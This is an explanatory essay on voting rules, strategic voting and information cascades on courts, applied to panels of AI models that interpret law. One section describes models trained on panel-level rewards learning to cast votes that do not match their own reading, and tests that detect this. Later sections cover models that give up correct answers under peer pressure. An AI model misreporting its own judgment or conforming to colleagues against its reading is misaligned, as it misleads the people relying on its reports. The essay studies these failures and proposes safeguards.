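A designer can find out which kind of disagreement a panel has by asking every member to answer again using the same stated method. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the choice of method. If it persists, at least one member is misapplying the method, or the method doesn't settle the question. A member told to argue against the majority adds a third kind of disagreement, which isn't evidence of either of the other two.

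To reduce errors, the court should settle on one method and vary the models and the supplementary sources. If it wants results from several methods, it can give each its own panel and report the results separately. The public would then see that the ordinance is void under one method and valid under another, instead of seeing a 3–2 vote that doesn't show why the panel split.

### Who chooses the mix

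After the Supreme Court struck down some of his economic programs, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 for the power to appoint up to six more justices. The plan failed, partly because its purpose was obvious. Whoever runs an AI panel could similarly shift the panel's decisions by changing one member's prompt from "present meaning" to "original meaning", and few people would notice.

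AI members are also easier to select for how they will vote. A president can only guess how a nominee will decide a future case, but an operator can run every candidate model on the pending case before choosing a panel. With 12 candidates and five seats, the operator has 792 possible panels. The choice could look technical, because the operator can describe almost any combination as an attempt to increase diversity.

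Honest selection can also bias a panel. Someone who chooses members by their errors needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides which readings count as errors. Using a language model to assess the candidates is no more neutral. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A court that let one model choose the other panel members could end up with a panel whose members make similar mistakes.

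The obvious protection is to fix the models, prompts and sources before anyone files the cases they will decide, and to publish them. Drawing members by lot from an approved pool would stop an operator from matching a panel to a case, but whoever controlled the pool could still influence who sits on the panels. Germany's parliament elects each constitutional court judge by a two-thirds vote in one of its two chambers, which usually forces rival parties to agree on candidates. A legislature could require the same majority to approve the list of models and the methods assigned to them.

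Even if the list of models is fixed, a company may change how a model votes by updating it. A court can prevent this by running copies of downloadable models on its own computers, but that excludes any stronger model that a company offers only through its own service.

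## Strategic voting

Condorcet's theorem assumes *sincere voting*, in which each member votes for the answer her own reading of the case supports. A judge who cares only about the court reaching the right result may have good reason to vote differently. Her vote matters to the result only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that changing it would change the outcome, and if it is pivotal, she can infer something about how her colleagues read the case.

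### Voting against one's own reading

Suppose a court can strike down a law only if all three judges vote to do so. Before anyone reads the briefs, the law is as likely to be valid as invalid. Each judge's reading is right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and they vote at the same time without discussing the case. If one judge reads the law as valid, then based on that reading alone, she should think there is a 70 percent chance that it is valid and vote to uphold it.

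But the law stands if either colleague votes to uphold it, so her vote matters only if both vote to strike it down. If they vote sincerely, two votes to strike mean that both read the law as invalid. Each reading shifts the odds by a factor of 7 to 3. Hers cancels one of theirs, which leaves odds of 7 to 3, or a 70 percent chance, that the law is invalid. So she should vote to strike it down, even though she reads it as valid.

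Her colleagues can reason the same way. But if all three always voted to strike, every law would fall and the court would be right half the time. Nobody could infer the judges' readings from their votes, so each judge would do better to go back to voting according to her own reading. In the stable outcome, judges who read the law as invalid vote to strike, and judges who read it as valid still vote to strike 31 percent of the time. At that rate, two votes to strike are just strong enough evidence to cancel the third judge's own reading, and she gains nothing by changing how she votes. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own.

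This court is right 65.8 percent of the time with sincere voting and 68.0 percent in the equilibrium. Both rates are lower than those of a single judge (70 percent) and of three judges deciding by simple majority (78.4 percent).

### When sincere voting is rational

In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out that most proofs of the theorem assumed sincere voting without asking whether it was rational. They showed that it often isn't, even when all voters want the same thing. If members are equally competent, sincere voting is an equilibrium only when the court's voting rule is the best way to combine sincere votes.

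Simple majority is the best rule in the example above. Under that rule, a judge's vote decides the outcome only when her two colleagues split. Their readings then cancel out, so she should follow her own.

Simple majority doesn't always have this property. Suppose the judges are quick to see violations and recognize 90 percent of invalid laws but only 60 percent of valid ones. Two colleagues will then split in 48 percent of cases when the law is valid and in 18 percent when it is invalid, so a split is evidence of validity. A judge who reads the law as invalid would put the probability that it is invalid at 69 percent from her own reading alone, but at only 46 percent if she assumes that her colleagues have split and her vote is pivotal, so she should vote to uphold the law.

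Unanimity can also be the best rule. Suppose the judges agree that the court should strike down a law only when it is at least 90 percent sure that the law is invalid. Two readings of "invalid" against one of "valid" make it only 70 percent sure, but three readings of "invalid" make it 93 percent sure. Sincere voting is then an equilibrium on a court of three that requires unanimity. It would not be one on a court of nine, because a judge who reads the law as valid, and supposes that all eight colleagues sincerely disagree, should be 99.7 percent sure that it is invalid and therefore vote to strike it down.

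### Unanimity on larger panels

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to criminal juries. In its model, strategic voting under a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and the probability of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. This challenges the usual defense of unanimity, which is that it protects innocent defendants even though it acquits more guilty ones.

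The table applies their model to the court in the first example, where the odds are even and readings are right 70 percent of the time. Striking down a valid law corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. The strategic columns are based on the assumption that all members follow the same strategy.

| Members | Sincere, unanimity: valid laws struck down | Sincere, unanimity: invalid laws upheld | Strategic, unanimity: valid laws struck down | Strategic, unanimity: invalid laws upheld | Simple majority: either error |
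|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 65.7% | 14.1% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 17.8% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 96.0% | 20.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 22.7% | 47.0% | 0% |

If the judges vote sincerely, requiring nine votes protects valid laws almost perfectly, but the court hardly ever strikes anything down. If they vote strategically, the court wrongly strikes down a fifth of valid laws, twice as many as under simple majority. On a court of three, unanimity protects valid laws better than simple majority does, even with strategic voting.

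Strategic voting raises the nine-member court's overall accuracy under unanimity from 52 to 66 percent, because the judges partly compensate for a rule that ignores most of their information. Andrew McLennan proved a similar general result in 1998. When all the members want the same result, some combination of strategies gives the panel its best chance of being right. No member can improve on that combination by changing only her own strategy, since it would not then have been the best, so it is an equilibrium. It is also at least as accurate as sincere voting. So if sincere voters become almost infallible in large numbers, strategic voters can as well.

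McLennan's result saves Condorcet's theorem from the problem of strategic voting, but it doesn't make unanimity a good rule. Under unanimity, the court of three is most accurate without discussing the case if two judges always vote to strike and leave the decision to the third. The court is then right 70 percent of the time, but it makes no use of the other two judges' views. The judges would also have to agree beforehand on who casts the deciding vote.

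### Talking before the vote

If the three judges tell one another their readings before they vote, they can all vote for whichever answer at least two readings support. The court is then right 78.4 percent of the time, even if the rule requires unanimity. No judge has a reason to lie, because all three want the same result.

Peter Coughlan replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He added communication to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial, and found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. When a jury that disagrees has to be replaced, a lone vote to convict can also change the outcome, by turning an acquittal into a retrial, so being pivotal no longer implies that everyone else favors conviction. This argument is less relevant to constitutional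 courts, because a court that lacks the votes to strike down a law normally leaves it in force.

Communication works less well when judges want different things. Suppose two of the three would strike down a law if they thought it more likely invalid than valid, while the third wants to be 90 percent sure. She would strike it down only if all three read it as invalid, but her colleagues would need only two such readings. Under simple majority, she has a reason to hide a reading of "invalid", because her colleagues might act on it even when one of them reads the law as valid. Under unanimity, she can safely reveal her reading because she can block the result. But a colleague who reads the law as valid then has a reason to claim to read it as invalid, hoping to convince her that all three agree.

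Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv reached a more general conclusion in 2007, which Iaryczower and Shum (2012) summarize in *The Value of Information in the Court*. If members can communicate enough before voting, a group can reach the same equilibrium results under any non-unanimous rule. The members talk, settle on an answer and then all vote for it. On a court of nine, one defector can't change the outcome whether the rule requires five votes or seven, so no member has a reason to defect. Unanimity is an exception because one defector can block the result. The conclusion describes what a group could do under different rules, and doesn't predict that judges would settle on the same answers under each. A court whose members always agreed to vote together would also hide its disagreements from the public.

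Timothy Feddersen later studied how different voting rules affect discussion. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, he told Chen (2002) that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

### Tests in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each group had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, where one jar stood for guilt and the other for innocence. Each member privately saw one ball, whose color indicated the correct jar 70 percent of the time.

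When conviction required unanimity and nobody could communicate, the theory predicted that people who saw an "innocent" ball would vote to convict 31 percent of the time in groups of three and 65 percent of the time in groups of six. They actually did so 36 and 48 percent of the time. Many people therefore voted against their own information, and they did so more often in the larger groups, but in groups of six they did so less often than predicted.

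Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. In the equilibrium for six jurors, unanimity convicts 18.6 percent of innocent defendants, compared with 7.0 percent if jurors vote sincerely and four votes are enough. But if jurors with "innocent" information vote to convict 48 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, unanimity convicts only about 6.5 percent. The probability of a unanimous conviction is the product of six individual probabilities, so a moderate departure from the equilibrium by each juror removes most of the predicted harm. A model in which people aim for the best choice but sometimes make mistakes could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts.

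The participants knew that their information was right 70 percent of the time, but no judge knows how often her own readings are right. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, therefore withheld the probabilities, so participants had to judge for themselves how reliable their information was. Participants still changed their votes with the voting rule, much as in earlier experiments. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found that letting groups talk freely before voting improved their decisions and made the differences between voting rules much smaller, as theorists of communication would expect.

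### Looking for strategy in Supreme Court votes

Researchers can't see what a Supreme Court justice privately thought of a case before she voted. Iaryczower and Shum tried to infer it from votes cast between 1953 and the court's 2008 term, using only cases in which all nine justices took part.

In Iaryczower and Shum's model, the law favors either the plaintiff (their name for whichever side appealed to the Supreme Court) or the defendant, but nobody observes which. Each justice receives a private signal about the answer. Justices differ in how precise their signals are and in how sure they have to be before ruling for the plaintiff, which the model calls bias. If the justices had precise signals and little bias, the court would rule unanimously, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant. A justice who votes the same way whatever her colleagues do looks biased, and one whose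 votes vary but often leave her in the minority looks imprecise. Iaryczower and Shum estimate, for example, that in economic cases from 1994 to 2004 Justice Stephen Breyer voted for the plaintiff 94 percent of the time when the law favored the plaintiff and 14 percent of the time when it did not.

Iaryczower and Shum find that, on average, a justice had about a 44 percent chance of voting differently from how she would have voted without any information about the particular case. In cases about basic rights, the figure was 38 percent. They take this as a sign that legal information matters a good deal on a court usually described in terms of ideology. For comparison, if the law favors the plaintiff in 57 percent of cases, an unbiased justice who always knew the right answer would depart from her initial leaning only 43 percent of the time. So 44 percent is a large effect, and it doesn't mean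 that justices ignored the law in the other 56 percent.

The 44 percent figure also does not show that justices vote strategically. Iaryczower and Shum estimated a sincere and a strategic version of the model, and the figure is nearly the same in both. The two versions differ in the bias they use to explain the votes. In basic-rights cases, Justice Anthony Kennedy needed to be 52 percent sure before ruling for the plaintiff if he voted sincerely, but only 18 percent sure if he voted strategically. The same votes could therefore come from a neutral justice or from one strongly inclined towards plaintiffs.

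They also ran an informal test for strategic voting. A sincere justice's votes should not depend on who her colleagues are, but the justices' votes did vary with their colleagues' ideology and qualifications in basic-rights and criminal cases, though not in economic and federalism cases. Persuasion or a habit of consensus, which Fischman thought could explain most such effects on the courts of appeals, would produce the same result.

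A further test asked whether the justices pooled their information before voting. If they did, only bias could make them disagree, so whenever two justices split in similar cases, the same one should always have favored the plaintiff. In 41 similar basic-rights cases, 34 of the 36 possible pairs of justices broke this pattern. Iaryczower and Shum regard this as strong evidence that the justices did not share much information. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they grouped cases by features such as whether both sides were private parties and whether the lower courts had agreed. Two cases could match on all of these features even if the plaintiff's side was liberal in one and conservative in the other, and the justice who favored the plaintiff would then change even if both justices were fully informed.

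### What unanimity would do to the court

Iaryczower and Shum also estimated how often the court reached the wrong result, and what would happen if it needed all nine votes to rule against the defendant. In basic-rights cases, they put the court's error rate below 2 percent for most of the period after Chief Justice Earl Warren left. It was usually between 2 and 6 percent under Warren, and above 10 percent for some combinations of justices.

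Requiring unanimity would raise the model's total error rate whether justices vote sincerely or strategically. Sincere justices would hardly ever rule wrongly for a plaintiff, but would often fail to rule for one who deserved to win. Strategic justices would wrongly rule for plaintiffs more often than they do under majority rule. The result for strategic justices matches the direction of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument, but it comes from applying the same theory to estimated justices, so it doesn't test whether real justices would behave that way.

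The low error rates depend on a larger assumption, that whatever makes the justices vote together, after allowing for their biases and the type of case, is the law. The model has no separate record of correct answers, so if all nine justices shared a mistaken reading, it would count that reading as correct. An error rate of 2 percent therefore estimates how often the justices' separate mistakes produce a wrong majority, and it leaves out their shared errors.

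Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Expertise*, re-estimated Iaryczower and Shum's model on the Supreme Court data. In the original formulas for voting probabilities, the characteristics of the justice and those of the case are mostly separate terms added together. In theory they should interact, because the same change in a case will affect a justice with precise signals differently from one with vague signals. Hansen and colleagues found that these interactions can matter for the results. They reproduced the original calculations, so their challenge concerns how far the estimates depend on the chosen formulas.

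### Whether judges fit the assumptions

The judge in the first example votes in ignorance of her colleagues' votes and has to imagine being pivotal. Judges on a US court of appeals give tentative votes in conference and can change them later. A judge who hears two colleagues say that the law is invalid doesn't need to suppose it, and if she changes her mind, she is responding openly to what they said. Her vote no longer matches her first reading, but it may well match her final one. (Speaking in turn creates other problems, because the first speaker can sway the rest.)

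To strike down a law she thinks valid, a judge would also have to sign an opinion whose reasons she doesn't believe, and later panels would have to follow that opinion if it is precedential. A juror gives no reasons for a guilty vote and doesn't bind later juries. Judges also care about their reputation for consistency, and many think their oath requires them to give their own view of the law even when voting otherwise would improve the court's result. The sincere version of Iaryczower and Shum's model describes such a judge. She wants her own vote to be right, so she has no reason to consider whether it will be pivotal.

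Shared error creates a different problem. Even a judge who cares only about the result can't tell whether voting against her reading would help unless she knows how errors are shared on her court. Austen-Smith and Banks treated members' errors as independent given the correct answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the correct answer "a very rough proxy" for everything that influences several votes at once. Suppose every judge gets the easy cases right and each judge is right 42 percent of the time on the rest, as in the cruder difficulty model earlier. A judge who reads the law as valid, and supposes that her two colleagues read it as invalid, can infer from the disagreement that the case is hard. On hard cases, two matching readings are more likely to be wrong than the one that opposes them, so the chance that the law is invalid is only 42 percent, and she should follow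 her own reading after all. In the copying model, however, the disagreement shows that nobody is copying the common signal, so the chance that the law is invalid remains at the original 70 percent.

### AI interpreters that vote strategically

The tests of model panels described so far can't answer this question. In Kohli's panel and on the Colombian questions, the models answered alone and the researchers counted the majority afterwards, so the models had no panel result to influence.

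A designer can keep votes sincere by asking each model what the law means under the chosen method, without mentioning the other members or the number of votes needed. Ordinary software can then count the answers under any rule. The main benefit of strategic voting is that it compensates for a bad rule, but here the designer can change the rule instead. The software can also collect each model's stated confidence, which a yes-or-no vote does not record.

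A model told to report its own reading may not do so. A tester can check by giving it the same cases several times, saying in some prompts that one vote is enough to strike down the law and in others that all three are needed. If its votes differ more between the two rules than between repeated runs of the same prompt, or between differently worded prompts that state the same rule, the model is responding to the rule. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers to the cases.

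Training raises a harder problem, because what a panel member learns depends on what its developer rewards in post-training:

| The developer rewards a model when | What the model has reason to learn |
|---|---|
| its own answer is correct | to report its best reading |
| the panel's ruling is correct | to cast whatever vote helps the panel, including against its own reading |
| it votes with the majority | to predict the other members |

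The second reward gives the models the common interest that McLennan assumed. Three models trained together under a unanimity rule might learn that two of them should always vote "void" and leave the decision to the third. The panel's accuracy, the court's only measure, would rise from 65.8 to 70 percent. But the two models' votes would no longer depend on whether a law was valid. If half the laws were valid, a tester scoring those votes would find each model right 50 percent of the time, even though each could read the law correctly 70 percent of the time. If the court later switched to simple majority without retraining the models, those two votes would strike down every law.

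The third reward is worse for accuracy because a model can earn it by learning the other members' habits, including mistaken ones. A court that buys a model as a panel member should ask which of these rewards its developer used, and compare the model's votes on a panel with its answers to the same questions when it decides alone.

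## The order of speaking and voting

A judge who votes sincerely may vote differently depending on whose view she hears first. Courts have adopted opposite orders, and some rules fix the order of voting but not of speaking.

### Who goes first

At the US Supreme Court, the chief justice opens the discussion of each case. The senior associate justice speaks next, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society, and the others follow in order of seniority. They then vote in the same order, so the newest justice speaks and votes last. All the other justices hear the chief justice's summary of the case before they speak, although his vote counts the same as theirs and the Court's *Supreme Court 101* (2026) calls him "First Among Equals", with no more influence on decisions than his colleagues.

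The reference entry *Conference* describes an older custom in which the justices spoke from senior to junior but voted from junior to senior. The reversal can't have done much to hide the senior justices' views from the newest justice, because she had already heard all eight colleagues speak before she voted.

Other courts also let junior members speak first, such as the Third Circuit and the UK Supreme Court, which starts with its most junior justice. The American Articles of War of 1806 required court-martial members to vote beginning with the youngest in commission. US courts-martial now vote by secret written ballot, and the junior member counts the votes.

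East Germany's code of criminal procedure made younger judges vote before older ones, lay judges before professionals and the presiding judge last. The commentary *Strafprozessrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StPO 1968* explains that this protected judges' independence from colleagues with more authority. But the presiding judge chose the order in which the judges spoke, so he could give his own view before anyone voted.

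Many European courts appoint a reporting judge, who studies the file in detail and proposes a ruling. At Austria's Supreme Court, under the statute in JUSLINE's *§ 5 OGHG Senate*, the reporting judge votes first, then the others from longest-serving to newest, and the presiding judge last. German courts also begin with the reporting judge and end with the presiding judge, but in between, junior judges vote before senior ones. Austria's labor courts have lay judges with specialist knowledge, and JUSLINE's *§ 13 ASGG Abstimmung* has them vote first at trial and directly after the reporting judge on appeal.

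Starting with the reporting judge gives the others the best-informed view, but it also exposes them all to any mistake she has made. How far they follow her seems to depend on the setting. In the three-judge chambers of Germany's constitutional court, the reporting judge in practice largely decides the case, while the eight-judge senates sometimes depart from her proposal.

### How a cascade starts

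An *information cascade* occurs when later voters follow earlier ones and ignore their own judgment. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992. To apply it to a court, suppose nine judges vote in turn on a law that is as likely to be valid as invalid. Each has a private reading that is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each sees the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, and wants her own vote to be right.

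The first judge follows her reading and votes "invalid". If the second judge reads the law as valid, the two readings cancel out, and we can assume she follows her own. The second judge's vote therefore reveals her reading either way.

Suppose the second judge also votes "invalid", and the third judge reads the law as valid. Two readings against one leave a 70 percent chance that the law is invalid, so the third judge votes "invalid" too. She would have done the same if she had read the law as invalid, so the fourth judge learns nothing from her vote. The fourth judge and everyone after her are then in the same position as the third, so the court votes 9–0 based on only two judges' readings.

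If the first two judges disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins once one side leads by two votes. Two judges are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time, so a long sequence settles on the correct answer with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 percent.

| Members | Right, voting at once | Right, voting in turn | Unanimous, voting at once | Unanimous, voting in turn |
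|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 37% | 58% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% | 17% | 58% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% | 4% | 58% |
| Limit | 100% | 84.5% | 0% | 58% |

On a court of three, voting in turn gives the same result as voting at once, because the third vote matters only after a split, and then the third judge follows her own reading. But voting in turn makes unanimity more common and weaker evidence that the decision is right. With nine judges, a 9–0 decision is wrong about 0.05 percent of the time when they vote at once and 15.5 percent of the time when they vote in turn.

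These results depend on what judges do when the evidence is balanced. *Steering the Herd* (2025) also assumes that they follow their own reading. In the 1992 model they toss a coin instead, which makes the second judge's vote a less reliable sign of that judge's reading, and the accuracy of a long sequence falls to 75.3 percent.

A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on little evidence. Two matching readings give odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. A later judge who knows that her own readings are right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so she should follow her own reading even when it contradicts the earlier votes. This is an argument for letting the most competent member vote late, after the others have revealed what they think.

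Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters had used, and earned money if they were right. Before guessing, each participant heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball drawn from the urn. The ball indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational for later participants to ignore their own ball.

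### When order should not matter

Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that voting order need not matter if members care about the panel's result rather than about being right themselves. Suppose the first four of nine judges vote "invalid" and the fifth reads the law as valid. In a cascade she would follow them. But under simple majority her vote decides the result only if the last four judges all vote "valid". The other eight votes would then be evenly split, so she should follow her own reading.

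If every judge reasons this way, nine judges voting in turn are right 90.1 percent of the time, the same as if they had voted simultaneously. Dekel and Piccione proved more generally that when a panel chooses between two options, any symmetric equilibrium of a simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium when members vote in turn. But voting in turn can have other equilibria, including ones in which members follow one another. The result also doesn't cover a judge who wants her own record to look right, since she has good reason to vote with the side likely to win.

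### Anchoring and deference to rank

Panel members may follow a colleague because of anchoring or deference to rank, as well as in a cascade. *Anchoring* means staying too close to the first opinion one hears, even if it contains no information. Deference to rank means following a senior colleague because of her position. If a chief justice speaks first and the others agree, they may have drawn a sensible inference from his vote, anchored on his description of the case or preferred not to contradict him.

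Having the chief speak last would help to show whether his influence comes from the speaking order. If his influence falls, order matters; if it stays the same, rank or expertise is a better explanation. To separate anchoring from a cascade, an experimenter could tell participants that a coin toss had chosen the first opinion. A rational voter would ignore that opinion, while an anchored one would still move towards it.

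The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Simultaneous votes prevent cascades and anchoring on an earlier vote, but they don't prevent deference if everyone already knows what the chief thinks. A junior judge may also still worry about how the chief will react to her vote.

### Votes that change after conference

The Supreme Court's conference vote is preliminary, so researchers can compare it with the final vote. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck did this for 1969 to 1985 and found that at least one justice switched sides in 36.6 percent of cases. If the nine justices switched independently, a rate of only 5 percent each would produce that figure. Comparing the two votes also can't show whether a draft opinion persuaded a justice or she merely went along.

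Some justices avoid committing themselves by passing when their turn comes. A chief justice who votes first may end up on the losing side and be unable to choose who writes the opinion. By passing, he can find out which side is winning before he votes. A 2005 study by Timothy Johnson, James Spriggs and Wahlbeck suggests that chief justices sometimes pass for this reason. A rule that puts the chief first therefore doesn't guarantee that his vote comes first.

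It is harder to measure whether talking helps judges reach better decisions. Matias Iaryczower, Xiaoxia Shi and Matthew Shum (2018) estimated a model of US appellate judges who communicate before voting, then calculated how often the same judges would err without communicating. Deliberation could help when judges tended to disagree beforehand and their private information was imprecise. Otherwise it tended to make the court less accurate. Talking can do harm in such a model because the three judges may settle on the wrong answer, and once each expects the other two to vote for it, no single vote can change the result.

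The finding is a reason not to assume that more discussion is always better. But like Iaryczower and Shum's estimates for the Supreme Court, it doesn't account for shared errors, so it can't show whether discussion corrects or spreads them.

### Language models that see one another's answers

Researchers can measure this directly with language models by asking them questions with known answers before and after they exchange views. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A majority vote usually decides the final answer. Because the first answers are independent, a tester can compare that result with a vote on the first answers alone.

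Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison on seven tests, using five copies of one small model. With Qwen2.5, a vote on the first answers was right 76.9 percent of the time on average, the best of nine debate arrangements 73.8 percent, and a single copy 72.1 percent. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0 percent.

The Qwen result depends heavily on one test. On simple arithmetic, voting scored 99 percent and the same debate arrangement scored 76 percent. On the other tests, both averaged about 73 percent. So the experiment shows that debate added little to a vote, but it doesn't show that debate usually makes models worse.

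Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat a model's beliefs as counts of evidence for each answer, and add one to an answer's count each time another model gives it. Suppose every model starts with seven counts for "void" and three for "valid". Each new answer a model sees is "void" with probability 0.7, so its belief in "void" may rise or fall in any one debate but stays at 70 percent on average. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

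The proof assumes that models count answers without judging the arguments for them. If a colleague points out a precedent that the others missed, a good interpreter should give that more weight than another vote. The theory therefore describes what happens when arguments make no difference, and can't show that arguments never matter.

Telling models to keep an answer if it matched the previous round's majority raised the average for one debate arrangement from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still slightly below the 76.9 percent for voting without debate.

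### When a correct member gives way

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three models of differing ability, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, on common-sense questions, general knowledge and school mathematics. Two rounds of debate gave lower accuracy than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes were small enough to be chance, but the largest was not. In that case, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40 to 28 percent on general knowledge.

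When models changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model with a correct answer was most likely to change it when neither of the other two models agreed. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for being correct did not significantly reduce these changes, and in many cases increased them.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an experiment that controlled what the other members said. When the others were unanimously wrong, a model became much more likely to give up a correct answer, but when they were unanimously right, they had a smaller effect in correcting a wrong one. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably fix this.

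The effect of discussion depends on both these rates and how often members are right to begin with. Discussion is riskier for a good panel than for a poor one, because a good panel has more correct votes to lose and fewer wrong votes to correct. If members are right 70 percent of the time and discussion misleads a tenth of those who are right, the panel loses 7 correct votes in 100. Discussion must then correct more than 23 percent of the wrong votes to raise the average. If members are right 90 percent of the time and discussion misleads the same share, it must correct more than 90 percent of the wrong votes.

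### When discussion helps

Debate helped most on puzzles whose answers members could check. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave three models statements by characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either, and asked them to identify each character's type. After debate, the majority solved 69.3 percent of four-character puzzles, up from 17.3 percent, and 36.0 percent of eight-character puzzles, up from 3.3 percent.

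Part of that gain may come from extra time to think, because the models discussed one character at a time and could revise each answer. A stronger model also broke ties. But checking clearly matters, since a contradiction in a logic puzzle doesn't depend on who points it out. Even so, models that started in a wrong majority usually failed to reach the correct answer. The best model in the study reached it in 34.4 percent of such cases, and the worst in 3.6 percent.

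*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) helps to explain why instructions alone don't solve the problem. Across three sets of questions and six methods of reducing conformity, whatever made models better at resisting colleagues' wrong answers also made them less likely to accept correct ones. Models conformed most when they had no independent way to check an answer. This suggests giving an AI interpreter the precedents and historical sources instead of a prompt telling it to stand firm.

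The type of task matters too. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting among models improved results by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, while requiring consensus improved them by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks. Constitutional cases involve both reasoning and knowledge, and none of these experiments tested contested constitutional questions, so it's unclear which result would carry over.

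### Speaking order among models

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) made models speak in turn for four rounds, rather than all at once as in some of the debates above. Each panel had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. On questions where the stronger and weaker models had given different answers alone, and the panel adopted one of those answers, it adopted the stronger model's answer 79.8 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. The panel's overall accuracy was 68.8 and 66.4 percent respectively.

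This is the opposite of what the cascade model implies. The stronger model often gave way when it spoke last, even though a more competent member in that position should be able to hear everyone and still overrule a mistake. Telling it to be less agreeable raised its success rate when speaking last from 58.8 to 68.4 percent, and the panel's accuracy to 68.1 percent. The experiment can't separate anchoring from majority pressure, because the two weaker models always spoke one after the other. When the stronger model spoke last, it faced two opposing models that had usually already agreed with each other.

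The same experiment shows why a sealed vote isn't always enough. Working alone, the weaker model was right 41.3 percent of the time and the stronger one 62.3 percent. Two copies of the weaker model would nearly always outvote the stronger one, so a vote without discussion would have been right only about 41 percent of the time. Discussion in either order did far better because the stronger model could persuade the two weaker ones.

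Order effects may also fade. In simulated political debates, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the first speaker, whether Republican or Democratic, initially pulled all three models toward its side, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

They last longer when members see only a running tally. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which populations of models recommended unfamiliar songs based on their lyrics, with or without seeing how many earlier participants had recommended each one. For all 13 models tested, when the software listed songs by popularity, the choices of the first 30 participants predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. In an earlier experiment with people, popularity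 moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups. The models showed no consistent correction, although those that reason before answering herded less.

This result doesn't measure error, because judgments about songs have no correct answer, and it isn't a clean comparison with people, because the two experiments differed in several ways. It is still a good reason not to show an AI interpreter the votes already cast.

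### Sealed votes before and after discussion

A panel can keep independent readings and still allow discussion by voting twice. Each member first submits a sealed vote with reasons. The court then reveals all the reasons together, the members discuss them, and each casts a second sealed vote. The court records both votes.

| Protocol | Records independent readings | Lets arguments change votes | Exposed to order or rank |
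|---|---|---|---|
| Open votes in turn | Only the first | Yes | Yes |
| Discussion, then a secret ballot | No | Yes | Yes, during discussion |
| One sealed vote | Yes | No | No |
| Sealed vote, discussion, second sealed vote | Yes | Yes | Only in the second vote |

Writing down a view may itself reduce conformity. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found in 1955 that people who had written down their own judgments of line length were less likely to follow a group that was wrong. But writing down a view could also make a judge slower to abandon a mistake, so a court should make it easy to change a first vote without embarrassment, for example by keeping first votes anonymous.

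With AI members, software can also hide who wrote each set of reasons and withhold the tally until after the second vote. It should shuffle the order of the reasons, because Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewpoints listed later had more influence. A tester can check whether a model responds to the arguments or to the vote count by showing it the same reasons twice, once with a false report that most members voted "void" and once with a false report that most voted "valid". If the model's vote changes to match the report, the court should not show it the tally.

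The designer also has to decide in advance which vote counts. If the panel has a test with known answers, it can use whichever vote was more accurate there. Without one, the second vote makes more sense when members can check one another's claims, such as what a precedent held. The first is safer when models of similar ability disagree about something none of them can check. A change in the result is a good reason for further review, whichever vote counts. If a panel votes 5–4 that the ordinance is void and then 9–0 that it is valid, a court that kept only the second vote would have no record that five members first thought it void.

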